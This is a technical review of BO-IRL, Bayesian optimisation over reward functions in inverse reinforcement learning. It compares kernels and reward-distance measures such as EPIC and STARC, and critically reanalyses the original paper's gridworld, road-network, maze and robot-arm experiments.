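Suppose the reward for a cell is a × tanh(bψ(s)), where θ = (a, b) and tanh is an S-shaped curve with tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Flipping the signs of both a and b changes none of the rewards, so θ = (2, 1) and θ′ = (−2, −1) give the same reward function. An RBF kernel with l = 1 gives them a correlation of only 0.00005.

Brown and colleagues correct errors of this kind by averaging the kernel over all the transformations σ that leave the function unchanged:

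k_G(θ, θ′) = (1/|G|) Σ k(σ(θ), θ′)

G is the group of these transformations, and |G| is their number. In the example, G contains the sign flip and the transformation that does nothing, so

k_G(θ, θ′) = ½ (k(θ, θ′) + k(−θ, θ′))

This is 0.5 between the two equivalent points and 0.5 between each point and itself, so their correlation is 0.5/0.5 = 1. Evaluating one point therefore also gives the NLL of the other.

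Brown and colleagues proved that averaging can save evaluations. Their bound concerns the maximum information gain, which is the most that T noisy evaluations can reveal about the function. For functions on a sphere in d dimensions, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/|G|. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν, the number of evaluations that guarantees a given accuracy falls by a factor of |G| to the power 1 + (d−1)/(2ν). For d = 10 and ν = 5/2, a single sign flip divides it by about 7. The minimum that any algorithm needs falls faster, with an exponent of 1 + (d−1)/ν, so the exact saving is unknown. (The paper's discussion swaps the two exponents, but its equations give them as here.)

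A kernel can improve the search even if it includes only some of the function's symmetries. One test function had six parameters, and its value stayed the same under all 720 reorderings of them. Kernels that averaged over only 6 or 2 of these reorderings still beat the plain kernel. In a nuclear-fusion design problem with 12 interchangeable parameters, averaging over all 479 million reorderings would have taken too much computation, but a kernel that used 24 of them found good designs where the plain kernel failed.

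Restricting the search to one copy of each point helped less. In the six-parameter test it did no better than ordinary BO, because an evaluation on one side of the boundary provides no information about points just across it.

This method would suit a reward function given by a small neural network. With six tanh units, swapping units and flipping signs gives 46,080 settings of the weights that all produce the same reward function, and averaging over a few dozen of them might help. Nobody seems to have tested this on reward functions.

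#### Why the bound does not cover shifts, shaping and scaling

The bound assumes a finite group of transformations that preserve distances. Adding a constant to the reward preserves distances, but there are infinitely many constants, and shaping adds another number that can be chosen freely for each state.

Averaging over shifts of θ2 also fails as the range of shifts grows, because the variance at every point approaches zero. For the gridworld kernel with l = 2, averaging over shifts from −100 to 100 shrinks the variance from 1 to about 0.025. Rescaling the variance back to 1 gives a usable kernel in the limit, but this is the RBF kernel without θ2.

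Scaling fails both conditions, because doubling two reward functions also doubles the distance between them. The formula then gives a kernel that is not even symmetric. For example, with l = 1, comparing 2 × 1 with 3 gives 0.61, but comparing 1 with 2 × 3 gives 0.000004. Users of BO-IRL should leave scaling out of the group anyway.

#### Taking the maximum instead of the average

Bardou, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware Bayesian Optimization via Max Kernels*, replace the average with a maximum, so two points are as similar as their closest copies. For shifts of θ2, this directly gives the RBF kernel without θ2. The maximum is not a valid kernel for some groups, so they calculate the covariance matrix of a set of points, set its negative eigenvalues to zero, and extend the corrected matrix to new points.

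The paper argues that averaging dilutes similarity. For a function that stays the same under rotation, an averaged RBF kernel with l = 0.5 gives a covariance of only 0.21 between two points at distance 1 from the centre in different directions, whereas taking the maximum over rotations gives 1. However, the variance at each point is also 0.21, so their correlation is still 1. Averaging distorts the search in a different way, because the GP starts with a standard deviation of 0.45 at that distance and 1 at the centre, which draws the search inwards for no good reason.

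The maximum kernel consistently outperformed averaging in tests that included the design of a wireless network, and its lead grew with the number of symmetries. Bounds based on how fast a kernel's eigenvalues shrink, as in Brown and colleagues' analysis, would predict that the maximum kernel performs similarly or worse, so they are a weak guide to which kernel will work best for search.

### Comparing policies instead of rewards

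Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Using Trajectory Data to Improve Bayesian Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, used BO to search over the parameters of a policy. In a task where a car has to reach the top of a hill, they saw the search with an ordinary kernel try many policies that had different parameters but took similar actions. Their kernel compares the trajectories that two policies produce:

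k = exp(−cD), where D = √KL(P‖P′) + √KL(P′‖P)

P and P′ are the two policies' distributions over trajectories, and c sets the kernel's width. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P′) is the average of log(P(τ)/P′(τ)) over trajectories τ from the first policy. The transition probabilities cancel in this ratio, so a user can estimate the divergence from recorded trajectories and the two policies' action probabilities, without a model of the dynamics.

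For the driver in the first town, with α = 1, the policy for w = 2 avoids left turns 88% of the time and the policy for w = 3 avoids them 98% of the time. This gives D = 0.63 and, with c = 1, a correlation of 0.53. If one policy never takes an action that the other sometimes takes, the divergence is infinite, so the kernel only suits policies with some randomness. The exponential of a negative distance also isn't always a valid kernel, so the covariance matrix might need the eigenvalue correction that Bardou and colleagues use.

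This measure would pass all three tests if it were applied to the Boltzmann policies of candidate reward functions. Adding a constant or shaping the reward leaves the policy unchanged, so D = 0 for trajectories of any length. Scaling the reward changes the policy, so D is positive. D would also be zero for reward functions that differ only by redistribution over next states, whereas the ρ-projection distinguishes between them.

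Comparing reward functions by their policies would take too much computation. Wilson and colleagues can compare untried policies because the parameters directly determine the action probabilities. They reweight trajectories from policies already tried, and the step they need to limit is running a new policy in the environment. In IRL, the user does not know a candidate reward function's action probabilities until they have solved for its policy. Finding the highest EI on a grid of 1,000 candidates would take 1,000 policy optimisations, ten times the whole gridworld budget. Once the user has a candidate's policy, they can calculate its NLL by adding up the log probabilities of the expert's actions, so they would not need the GP to predict it.

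### Putting reward functions in a standard form

In an episode with a single choice among three actions, one reward function might give rewards of (1, 3, 5) and another (12, 16, 20). Subtracting each function's average leaves (−2, 0, 2) and (−4, 0, 4). Dividing each list by its length, the square root of its sum of squares, turns both into (−0.71, 0, 0.71), so the two reward functions differ only by a constant and a scale.

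In longer tasks, the standard form also has to remove shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, do this in their EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) with the formula

C(R)(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + E[γR(s′,A,S′) − R(s,A,S′) − γR(S,A,S′)]

The expectation averages over independently drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward, the average of γR(s′,A,S′) changes by −γφ(s′) plus a constant, and the average of −R(s,A,S′) changes by φ(s) plus another constant. The φ terms cancel the shaping, and the last term of the formula cancels the constants. Unlike with the ρ-projection, the cancellation is exact for trajectories of any length. When γ = 0, the formula reduces to subtracting the average reward, as in the example.

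EPIC then computes the correlation r between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − r)/2). Equivalent reward functions have a distance of 0 and opposite ones a distance of 1. The functions (5, 3, 1) and (5, 1, 3) agree on the best action but are 0.5 apart. This difference matters if the best action becomes unavailable, because an agent that has learned the second function when the first is correct will then choose the worst action. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example.

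#### When the distance gives a valid kernel

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show in *STARC* that EPIC is half the straight-line distance between the two reward functions' standard forms, after each is divided by its length. An RBF kernel on this distance is therefore valid for the same reason that ρ-RBF is, as long as the transitions and the distributions used for the averages stay fixed during the search.

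This argument does not work for every distance. With the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences), exp(−distance/l) is a valid kernel, but the RBF formula, which squares the distance, can give an invalid kernel for some length scales.

The conversion is linear, so if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the user can convert each feature once and combine the results for any new θ. Without the division by length, this amounts to an RBF kernel with stretched and tilted axes, which could follow a diagonal direction in parameter space. Separate length scales for each parameter cannot do this. This is also a possible construction, not a published method for IRL.

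#### Why dividing by scale can be wrong

Under the Boltzmann model with α = 1, the best action has a probability of 87% with rewards (1, 3, 5) and 98% with rewards (12, 16, 20). If an expert chooses the best action 100 times in a row, the NLLs are 14.3 and 1.8. A kernel based on EPIC gives the two reward functions a correlation of 1, so the GP can model the difference in NLL only as noise.

Dividing by length causes the opposite error near zero. The rewards (−0.001, 0, 0.001) and (0.001, 0, −0.001) both predict almost random behaviour and have nearly the same NLL, but their EPIC distance is 1, the maximum.

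Subtracting the average and skipping the division fixes this. With l = 3, the correlation between (1, 3, 5) and (12, 16, 20) is then 0.64, compared with almost zero for an RBF kernel on the original rewards.

Removing scale makes sense if the user fits α separately for every candidate. The first reward function with α = 2 makes the same predictions as the second with α = 1, so the two have the same best NLL. If the model's Q-values assume optimal behaviour, the user could solve for each policy once and then try many values of α.

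Removing scale also makes sense when choosing diverse candidates after the search, where EPIC could measure how different two candidates are. In one of Gleave and colleagues' gridworlds, two reward functions have the same optimal policy when movement is reliable but different optimal policies when the agent can slip. Their EPIC distance is 0.27.

#### Coverage

EPIC doesn't require the transition probabilities, but it needs a set of transitions that covers the behaviour of interest. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage to illustrate this. Mirage matches the true reward in a maze except near one rarely visited place, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Its measured distance from the true reward depended on which transitions they used.

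| Source of transitions | EPIC distance from Mirage to the true reward |
|---|---|
| Random policy | 0.017 |
| Expert policy | 0.00005 |
| Mixture of both | 0.397 |

Policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4 on average, compared with −5.2 for those trained on the true reward. The ρ-projection has the same weakness when the stored trajectories miss an important cell. The mixture works better because its expert actions often take the agent around the wall and its random actions lead it away from the goal.

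For the other learned reward functions in this experiment, EPIC distances varied by less than a factor of two across the three sources. The functions closest to the true reward also produced the best policies, even in a maze with the wall in a different place. This is evidence that EPIC predicts returns, but predicting returns is different from predicting an NLL.

EPIC also averages over transitions that cannot happen, because it draws S and S′ independently. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this tests learned reward functions outside their training data, where their values may be inaccurate. It proposes DARD, which uses transitions that follow the dynamics. The problem is smaller in the coin gridworld, where a formula determines every reward, but it would matter if the reward function were a neural network.

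Gleave and colleagues also describe a simpler distance, based on the correlation between the total returns that two reward functions give to stored trajectories. When starting states varied, the distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.56, because shaping changes the return by a different amount for each starting state. BO-IRL avoids this problem by comparing only trajectories with the same starting state.

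#### Using the dynamics

EPIC does not remove redistribution over next states. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that removes redistribution as well as shaping and scale. One standard form in this family, called value-adjusted levelling (VAL), is

c(R)(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

The next state S′ follows the real dynamics, and V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. Calculating V^π requires no policy optimisation, because π is the same for every candidate. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, because only the expected reward of each action remains.

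Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, they also measured how well different distances correlated with the return lost by optimising the wrong function. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for VAL with straight-line distances. With L1 distances, VAL reached 0.873.

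They also describe a minimal standard form, the equivalent reward function with the smallest length. The straight-line distance between two minimal forms is the shortest distance between any equivalent of one reward function and any equivalent of the other. An RBF kernel on this distance is therefore Bardou and colleagues' maximum kernel for shaping and redistribution, and it is valid without correcting its eigenvalues.

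The user needs either the transition probabilities or the ability to sample from them, and estimates from samples can be inaccurate. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy was 0.90 instead of 0, and the estimated distance between the reward function and its exact opposite was 1.71. Skalse and colleagues point out that the estimates still ranked the reward functions correctly, but a kernel depends on the distances themselves. With l = 0.5, a distance of 0.90 gives a correlation of 0.20 when it should be 1.

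| Measure | Constant or shaping | Scaling | Needed for each new candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged kernel | Needs an infinite average | Separate if left out of the group | One kernel value per symmetry |
| Behaviour kernel | Same | Separate | Its policy |
| EPIC | Same | Same | Its rewards on a set of transitions |
| VAL, divided by length | Same | Same | Its rewards, and the dynamics or samples |
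| VAL, not divided | Same | Separate | Its rewards, and the dynamics or samples |

For BO-IRL with fixed α and known dynamics, VAL without the division looks like the best replacement for the ρ-projection. It doesn't need long trajectories or random trajectories that happen to resemble the expert's, and it doesn't level off when a reward function strongly favours the demonstrations. But it weights differences in reward equally whether or not they affect the demonstrated behaviour, so it may place many reward functions with similar NLLs far apart.

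### Uses in searches over reward functions

None of the measures in the table seems to have served as the kernel in a published Bayesian search over reward functions. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (2019) used BO to choose the parameters of an auxiliary reward, with EI and a Matérn kernel that has a separate length scale for each parameter. It trained a policy with each reward and scored that policy on validation tasks, so the goal was to perform well rather than to explain an expert's behaviour.

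*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) used EPIC in a different kind of search, making it part of the objective that its algorithm optimises. To its authors' knowledge, this was the first use of EPIC in an objective. Earlier work had mostly used it to evaluate reward functions after training.

The use closest to BO-IRL's is in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), where an algorithm learns a reward function by asking a person to compare trajectories. It chooses questions that should make the learned reward match the true one, ignoring differences that do not matter. One version measures this match with EPIC and another with the distance between ρ-projections. Both versions use a distance to help choose questions, whereas BO-IRL uses one to help predict the NLL of an untried reward function.

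## What the experiments found

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested BO-IRL on the coin gridworld, the road network of Börlange, a ball in a maze and a simulated robot arm. They wanted to know whether it finds several reward functions that explain the demonstrations, and whether it finds a good one with fewer policy optimisations than other methods need. They ran BO-IRL with the ρ-RBF kernel and, for comparison, with the RBF and Matérn kernels.

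### The four tasks

The gridworld uses the three reward parameters of the running example, of which only θ0 and θ1 affect behaviour.

The Börlange map consists of 7,288 stretches of road, called links. There are 20,199 states, each defined by the link a car is on and the link it came from. An action is a choice of the next link. The reward for entering a link is a weighted sum of four features: the driving time along the link, the type of turn, a constant for every link, and whether the car made a u-turn. BO-IRL learned the first three weights, while the weight on u-turns stayed at −20.

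In the appendix, the last feature is 0 for a u-turn and 1 for any other move. With a weight of −20, this would penalise every move except u-turns, so the experiments presumably used the opposite coding. The appendix also describes the turn feature in terms of right turns, but the main text discusses a penalty for left turns.

Nobody knows the reward functions of the real drivers in the Börlange data. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore built a simulated version in which the expert's weights are −2 for time, −1 for turns, −1 for each link and −20 for u-turns. They generated 20,000 trips and kept 635 that they considered informative. In a separate test, they used 54 real trips from different starting points to the same destination.

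In Point Mass Maze, a ball has to reach a target at position θ. The printed reward is the distance between the ball and θ, which would give higher rewards farther from the target, so a minus sign seems to be missing.

In Fetch-Reach, a robot arm has to move its gripper to a randomly placed target. The reward is 0 when the gripper is within θ0 of the target, and θ1 otherwise. A negative θ1 therefore penalises the arm for being farther away than θ0, and a positive one rewards it.

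| Task | Bounds of the learned parameters | Demonstrations | K | M | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | θ0: ±2, θ1: ±10, θ2: ±4 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| Börlange, simulated | All three weights: ±2.5 | 635 | 10 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Börlange, real trips | All three weights: ±2.5 | 54 | 10 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Point Mass Maze | Both coordinates: ±1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 100 |
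| Fetch-Reach | θ0: 0 to 0.25, θ1: ±1.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | At least 90 |

### How quickly the methods matched the expert

Balakrishnan and colleagues judged a learned reward function by training a policy on it and measuring how much of the true reward that policy collected on average. A trial succeeded if this matched the expert's average. For BO-IRL, they used the reward function with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) found so far. This test evaluates only one reward function, so it doesn't show whether the search found several.

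The experiments compared BO-IRL with Bayesian IRL, which takes a random walk through reward functions, and with guided cost learning (GCL) and adversarial IRL (AIRL), which train a policy and a reward function together. The table gives the average number of iterations each method took to succeed, with the standard deviation, and its success rate in brackets.

| Method | Gridworld | Börlange, simulated | Point Mass Maze |
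|---|---|---|---|
| BO-IRL, ρ-RBF | 16.0 ± 15.6 (70%) | 2.0 ± 1.1 (100%) | 51.4 ± 23.1 (80%) |
| BO-IRL, RBF | 30.0 ± 34.4 (50%) | 9.5 ± 6.3 (80%) | 28.0 ± 4 (20%) |
| BO-IRL, Matérn | 22.2 ± 12.2 (60%) | 5.6 ± 3.8 (100%) | 56 ± 29 (20%) |
| Bayesian IRL | 630.5 ± 736.9 (80%) | 98 ± 167.4 (80%) | Not applicable |
| AIRL | 70.4 ± 23.1 (70%) | 80 ± 36.3 (100%) | 90.0 ± 70.4 (80%) |
| GCL | 277.5 ± 113.1 (40%) | 375 ± 68.7 (80%) | No successes (0%) |

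Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that BO-IRL with ρ-RBF needed the fewest iterations in every setting. In the maze, however, the RBF kernel averaged fewer iterations, 28.0 against 51.4 for ρ-RBF.

#### Averages over successful trials

The RBF kernel's average number of evaluations in the maze is low because it leaves out failed trials. The kernel failed in 80% of trials, and each search could run for 100 evaluations, so counting each failure as 100 would have made the average at least 80. The reported averages for BO-IRL and AIRL in the gridworld are also too low to include their failures.

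Counting every failed trial as 100 evaluations gives a fairer comparison between the kernels. In the gridworld, the average number of evaluations becomes 41 for ρ-RBF, 53 for Matérn and 65 for RBF. In the maze, it becomes 61 for ρ-RBF, 86 for RBF and 91 for Matérn. The ρ-RBF kernel then has the lowest average in both tasks, though its lead over Matérn in the gridworld is modest.

The number of trials also matters, and although Balakrishnan and colleagues do not state it, the figures fit ten per method. For example, two successes after 24 and 32 iterations would give exactly the 28.0 ± 4 reported for the RBF kernel in the maze. If each method had ten trials, then in the gridworld ρ-RBF succeeded 7 times and RBF 5 times. Two equally good kernels would differ by at least this much about 65% of the time. In the maze, ρ-RBF would have succeeded 8 times and RBF twice. Equally good kernels would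 differ by at least that much only about 2% of the time, so the maze result is much stronger evidence for ρ-RBF.

Bayesian IRL succeeded in one more gridworld trial than BO-IRL, which is equally weak evidence that it is more reliable. The standard deviation of its iteration count, 736.9, is larger than the average of about 630, which means that a few trials took far longer than the rest. A typical successful trial may have needed far fewer iterations than the average.

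#### What one iteration involves

Each iteration of BO-IRL and of Bayesian IRL requires solving for a policy, so comparing their iteration counts, 16.0 and 630.5, is a reasonably fair way to compare how many policy optimisations they need. The comparison is less fair as a test of what the methods are for, because Bayesian IRL is designed to sample the whole posterior, whereas BO-IRL is designed to search for the lowest NLL.

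Each iteration of AIRL or GCL improves the current policy only a little. In the gridworld, AIRL took 4.4 times as many iterations as BO-IRL, so it would finish sooner if each of its iterations took less than 23% as long as one of BO-IRL's. The break-even point is 2.5% in Börlange and 57% in the maze. AIRL probably has the best chance of being faster in the maze, because each BO-IRL evaluation there involves a complete run of proximal policy optimisation.

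One reviewer asked Balakrishnan and colleagues for run times, and the meta-reviewer asked them to include their comments on run time in the final version. The published paper acknowledges that AIRL and GCL take less computation time, and that the standard kernels are faster to compute than ρ-RBF, but it gives no measured run times. It also notes that AIRL and GCL return only one reward function. A user who wanted several would have to run either method repeatedly from different starting points, and the runs might all return the same one.

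BO-IRL has another advantage in the gridworld and Börlange, where the transition probabilities are known. It can use them to compute a policy exactly, while AIRL and GCL have to collect trajectories from the environment as if the probabilities were unknown. This practical benefit comes from the choice of policy solver, not from Bayesian optimisation or the kernel.

#### The effect of bad starting points

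Balakrishnan and colleagues chose starting points with high NLL, which may have made the task harder for some kernels than for others. In the gridworld, a few bad results are enough for a search with ρ-RBF to rule out much of the coin-avoiding half of the search space, which gives it an advantage over the RBF kernel.

The gap might be smaller with random starting points. If five starting points came from anywhere in the gridworld's search space, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was in the coin-seeking half, so the search could begin near a reasonable reward function with any kernel. Without a test from random starting points, it is hard to know how much of the kernel's advantage an ordinary user would see.

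The iteration counts may also leave out the starting evaluations. The printed algorithm performs these in addition to its budget, and Balakrishnan and colleagues do not say how many there were. This makes little difference in the maze but could matter in Börlange. For example, five starting evaluations would raise the average from 2.0 to 7.0 for ρ-RBF and from 5.6 to 10.6 for Matérn, so Matérn's average would be 1.5 times that of ρ-RBF instead of 2.8 times.

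#### Missing baselines

The experiments do not include a random search over the same parameters, which would have been a useful comparison because the search spaces are small. For the maze, a 10×10 grid of target positions uses the same 100 evaluations and puts a candidate within about 0.14 of any possible target, in a space two units wide. In simulated Börlange, random guessing would also take about two iterations on average if half of the reward functions in the search space were good. The other two kernels needed more iterations, which suggests that the space is not quite that easy.

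The experiments also leave out ordinary maximum-entropy IRL with the same few parameters. A reviewer of Balakrishnan and colleagues' paper noted its claim that the method needs fewer exact policy evaluations than maximum-entropy methods, and suggested testing this in the gridworld and Börlange. The researchers tried a maximum-entropy version that uses a neural network as the reward function. It never reached the expert's return in the gridworld, and Börlange had too many states for it to be practical, so they left it out of the table.

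A neural network is a poor substitute for a reward function with three parameters. A simpler baseline would adjust the same three parameters by gradient descent, restarting from several random points. It would also produce several reward functions, and its number of policy optimisations could be compared directly with BO-IRL's. The experiments support the claim that BO-IRL needs fewer policy optimisations than Bayesian IRL, but they largely leave untested how it compares with maximum-entropy IRL.

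The small number of parameters affects how far these results generalise. BO-IRL learned three parameters in the gridworld and Börlange tasks, and two in each of the others. Balakrishnan and colleagues replaced the neural network reward function from the original maze experiment with two coordinates. They list larger reward spaces as future work.

### The real trips in Börlange

The 54 real trips were the only test without a simulated expert. Their true reward is not available, so Balakrishnan and colleagues compared the NLLs found by BO-IRL, AIRL and GCL. BO-IRL found low NLLs within a few iterations with every kernel. GCL and AIRL improved slowly, and AIRL's training became unstable after 55 iterations, which the authors attribute to overfitting.

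The ρ-RBF kernel did slightly worse than RBF and Matérn. The difference was small and came from one set of trips, so it does not show that the projection is harmful. But it weakens the case for the kernel, which took the fewest iterations in the simulated version of the same road network.

Part of the explanation may be that parameter distance, which the standard kernels use, is a more reasonable measure of similarity here than in the gridworld. The Börlange reward has no parameter like the gridworld's θ2, and a small change to a weight changes the reward of every trip proportionately. Poor coverage may also weaken the projection, since 2,000 random drives are unlikely to include many sensible routes through a town. Neither explanation has been tested.

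The comparison also doesn't show which reward function would best predict a new driver or a new destination, because it uses the NLL of the same 54 trips used in the search. A slightly lower NLL might reflect a better description of the drivers or a closer fit to chance details of their routes. Some of the trips could have served as a test set.

### Evidence for several solutions

Balakrishnan and colleagues plot the GP's predicted NLL as evidence for multiple solutions. The plots for all four tasks show more than one region of low NLL. In the gridworld and simulated Börlange, the search also found candidates with a lower NLL than the expert's true reward.

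The gridworld is small enough to calculate the NLL across the parameter space, so the predictions can be checked against the true values. After 30 iterations, the surface predicted with ρ-RBF resembled the true one, while the RBF and Matérn kernels gave poor approximations. Balakrishnan and colleagues also report that the GP's uncertainty was low in the low-NLL regions, so the search had spent its evaluations there. The comparisons are by eye, and the paper gives no measure of prediction error. They support ρ-RBF in the task that most clearly shows the problem it was designed to solve.

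The low-NLL reward functions in Börlange form bands. Those along a band have roughly the same trade-off between travel time and left turns and differ mainly in scale, so they are less diverse than they look. For example, weights of −2 for time and −1 for a left turn make a left turn equivalent to half a unit of travel time, as do weights of −1 and −0.5. If two routes differ only in time and left turns, both sets of weights rank them the same way in any town. Reward functions on opposite sides of a band have different trade-offs and could rank new routes differently, but nobody has reported how often they do.

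The maze and the robot arm give better evidence of real diversity. In the maze, two candidates far apart in parameter space place the target in different locations, so a policy trained on one may move the ball somewhere the other does not reward. In Fetch-Reach, candidates differ in how close the gripper has to get, and the policies trained on them had different success rates.

Balakrishnan and colleagues do not count the distinct solutions or measure how differently the resulting policies behave. They could have done so with little extra work, because BO-IRL already solves for a policy at every candidate reward function it evaluates. Comparing those policies on a common set of states would show how many kinds of behaviour the low-NLL candidates produce.

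#### The comparison with Bayesian IRL

In the gridworld and Börlange experiments, Balakrishnan and colleagues compared BO-IRL's plots with the posterior from Bayesian IRL under a uniform prior. They reported that Bayesian IRL gave high probability to reward functions near the true one but missed other regions that were equally probable. One of the paper's reviewers asked whether the difference came from the search methods or from the likelihoods they used. Bayesian IRL uses a Boltzmann model of single actions, and the reviewer understood BO-IRL to use the maximum-entropy model of whole trajectories. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer was still unsure but supported the paper.

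The likelihoods in Bayesian IRL and BO-IRL are closer than the reviewer assumed, because BO-IRL's NLL also adds up the log probabilities of single actions, but they may still differ. If Bayesian IRL used twice the α implicit in BO-IRL's policies, reward functions half the size would give the same predictions. The regions of high probability would then move even if both searches worked perfectly.

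The plots also show different quantities. Suppose two candidates have NLLs of 100 and 108. Both fall within a 10% band, so they would look similar in BO-IRL's plot. Under a uniform prior, however, the first is about 3,000 times as probable as the second, so an accurate posterior would give the second almost no weight by comparison. Many of the regions that Bayesian IRL appears to miss could therefore have been correctly assigned low probability.

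This argument does not explain the candidates with a lower NLL than the true reward. If the two methods used the same likelihood, these candidates would have a higher posterior density than the true reward, and a long enough random walk should visit the regions around them in proportion to each region's total probability. In that case, if Bayesian IRL missed substantial regions of this kind, its random walk was probably too short. Calculating both methods' likelihoods at the same set of reward functions would show whether different likelihoods or a short random walk explains the result.

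### A better fit with worse performance

The Fetch-Reach experiment gives the clearest reason not to trust the candidate with the lowest NLL. At iteration 11, the best reward function had a small distance threshold, so the arm had to bring its gripper close to the target to avoid the penalty. By iteration 90, the search had found one with a lower NLL but a much larger threshold. This function gives the same reward to every position within a wide sphere around the target.

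Suppose the gripper starts 0.30 from the target. With a threshold of 0.05, it has to move 0.25 closer before the penalty stops. With a threshold of 0.25, it only has to move 0.05 closer, and can then stop or move around inside the sphere without penalty. A demonstration that goes straight to the target is optimal under both reward functions, so an optimality test cannot reject the larger threshold. But a policy trained with that threshold gets no additional reward for finishing the task.

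Balakrishnan and colleagues measured how often policies trained on the learned rewards completed the task. With the ρ-RBF kernel, the success rate rose and then fell in later iterations as the search found reward functions that fitted the demonstrations better but missed the goal. ρ-RBF still achieved higher success rates than the other two kernels. The comparison excludes AIRL and GCL because the available code did not work with the environment.

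Surprisingly, the larger threshold had a *lower* NLL. With that threshold, a policy gains nothing by moving closer once the gripper is inside the wide sphere, so it should spread its probability over many actions. A policy with the smaller threshold should still favour moving towards the target, as the expert does. If both policies were solved exactly, the smaller threshold should therefore predict the demonstrations better.

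The policy solver may explain the result. With a small target, the solver has fewer chances to discover how to avoid the penalty, so it may produce a poor policy even for a good reward function. A larger target is easier to find, and a policy trained on it might at least move in the right direction. The NLL would then reflect both how well a reward described the expert and how easily the solver learned from it.

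Chance may also have contributed, because averaging the likelihood over three runs of policy optimisation still leaves some noise. If 90 reward functions all had the same true NLL, the lowest of the 90 noisy measurements would be about 2.5 standard deviations too low. The longer a search runs, the more likely it is to pick a reward function that scored well by luck. Rerunning policy optimisation for the best few candidates with new random seeds would show how much of their advantage was real.

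A similar pattern appeared in the maze. BO-IRL came close to the true target position by iteration 4, but between iterations 9 and 20 it moved to other positions with a lower NLL. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that these lower NLLs did not lead directly to a higher return. As in Fetch-Reach, they used a learning algorithm to approximate the policies, so errors in those policies could have affected both results.

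The iteration counts rely on knowing the true reward, which shows when the search first matches the expert. An ordinary user sees only the NLL, which may keep falling after performance has begun to get worse. In Fetch-Reach, such a user would have had no reason to stop at iteration 11. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that "blindly" minimising the NLL can lead to poor policies, and suggest that users examine the candidates or change how they represent the state. They recognised the better candidate in this experiment because they already knew what the arm was supposed to do.

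### The contradictory maze results

In the main table, ρ-RBF succeeded in 80% of Point Mass Maze trials and Matérn in 20%, and ρ-RBF also took slightly fewer iterations when it succeeded. This contradicts the appendix, which cites the same table as showing that Matérn outperformed ρ-RBF. According to another passage in the appendix, the standard kernels failed to find a good reward function in the maze.

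The remark is probably left over from an earlier draft. The reviewers saw weaker maze results than those later published, and one asked why every method did so badly on what looked like the easiest problem. Balakrishnan and colleagues then raised the limit from 50 to 100 evaluations for BO-IRL, and from 100 to 1,000 iterations for AIRL and GCL. Success rates improved, and the published table gives the new figures.

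If this explanation is right, the published figures are the ones to use. They also show how much the ranking depends on the iteration limit. ρ-RBF's average of 51.4 iterations is above the original limit, so many of its successes must have come after the first experiment stopped. The RBF kernel's two likely successes, at 24 and 32 iterations, would have counted under the original limit. A user who could run only 30 or 40 policy optimisations in a task like this might see little benefit from ρ-RBF.

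### Replications and later work

No independent replication of BO-IRL seems to have appeared between 2021 and 2026. A lack of materials is unlikely to be the reason, since three of Balakrishnan and colleagues' four reviewers judged the work reproducible and one praised its well-documented code. The first author does not seem to have published a direct successor either. ML Anthology's index page *Balakrishnan, Sreejith* lists only BO-IRL.

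*Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026) later used parts of the same approach, a GP and expected improvement, to tune the reward for a simulated car that learns to park. The search tries to maximise the average score of the car's trajectories, so the designer must already have a way to score parking, whereas BO-IRL has to infer what counts as good behaviour from demonstrations. Success in the parking task therefore supports using Bayesian optimisation for expensive reward searches, but it does not test whether the NLL is a good objective or ρ-RBF is a good kernel.

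Other researchers have kept working on the problems BO-IRL was meant to solve, without building on its search. Bajgar and colleagues reduce the computation that Bayesian IRL needs by sampling Q-values first and calculating rewards from them. Kim and colleagues present their linear constraints as an alternative to likelihood-based methods, because the constraints require no probabilistic model of the expert.

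In the published experiments, BO-IRL never learned more than three parameters, so they do not establish the claim in the 2025 review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* that BO can simplify high-dimensional parameter spaces in IRL. The projection can reduce a reward function of any size to a short list of numbers, but nobody has shown that those numbers predict the NLL well when the reward function has dozens or thousands of parameters.

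## The cost of solving for a policy at every candidate

To score a reward function, BO-IRL has to find the policy an agent would follow under it. Bayesian optimisation limits how many policies BO-IRL has to find, but doesn't make any of them easier to find. The difficulty of finding each policy therefore largely determines which problems the method can handle.

### Where the computation goes

Balakrishnan and colleagues published no run times, but the computation can be roughly estimated from the size of the Börlange road network, which has 20,199 states with six actions in each. If γ = 0.99, dynamic programming takes about 690 passes over the network to reduce the error in the Q-values to a thousandth of its starting size.

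| Step | Calculation | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Find one policy | 20,199 states × 6 actions × 690 passes | 84 million |
| Project one candidate for the kernel | 20,010 returns × 4 features | 80,000 |
| Refit the GP after 50 evaluations | 50³ | 125,000 |

None of the 20,010 returns requires a policy, because the program only applies the new reward weights to stored feature totals.

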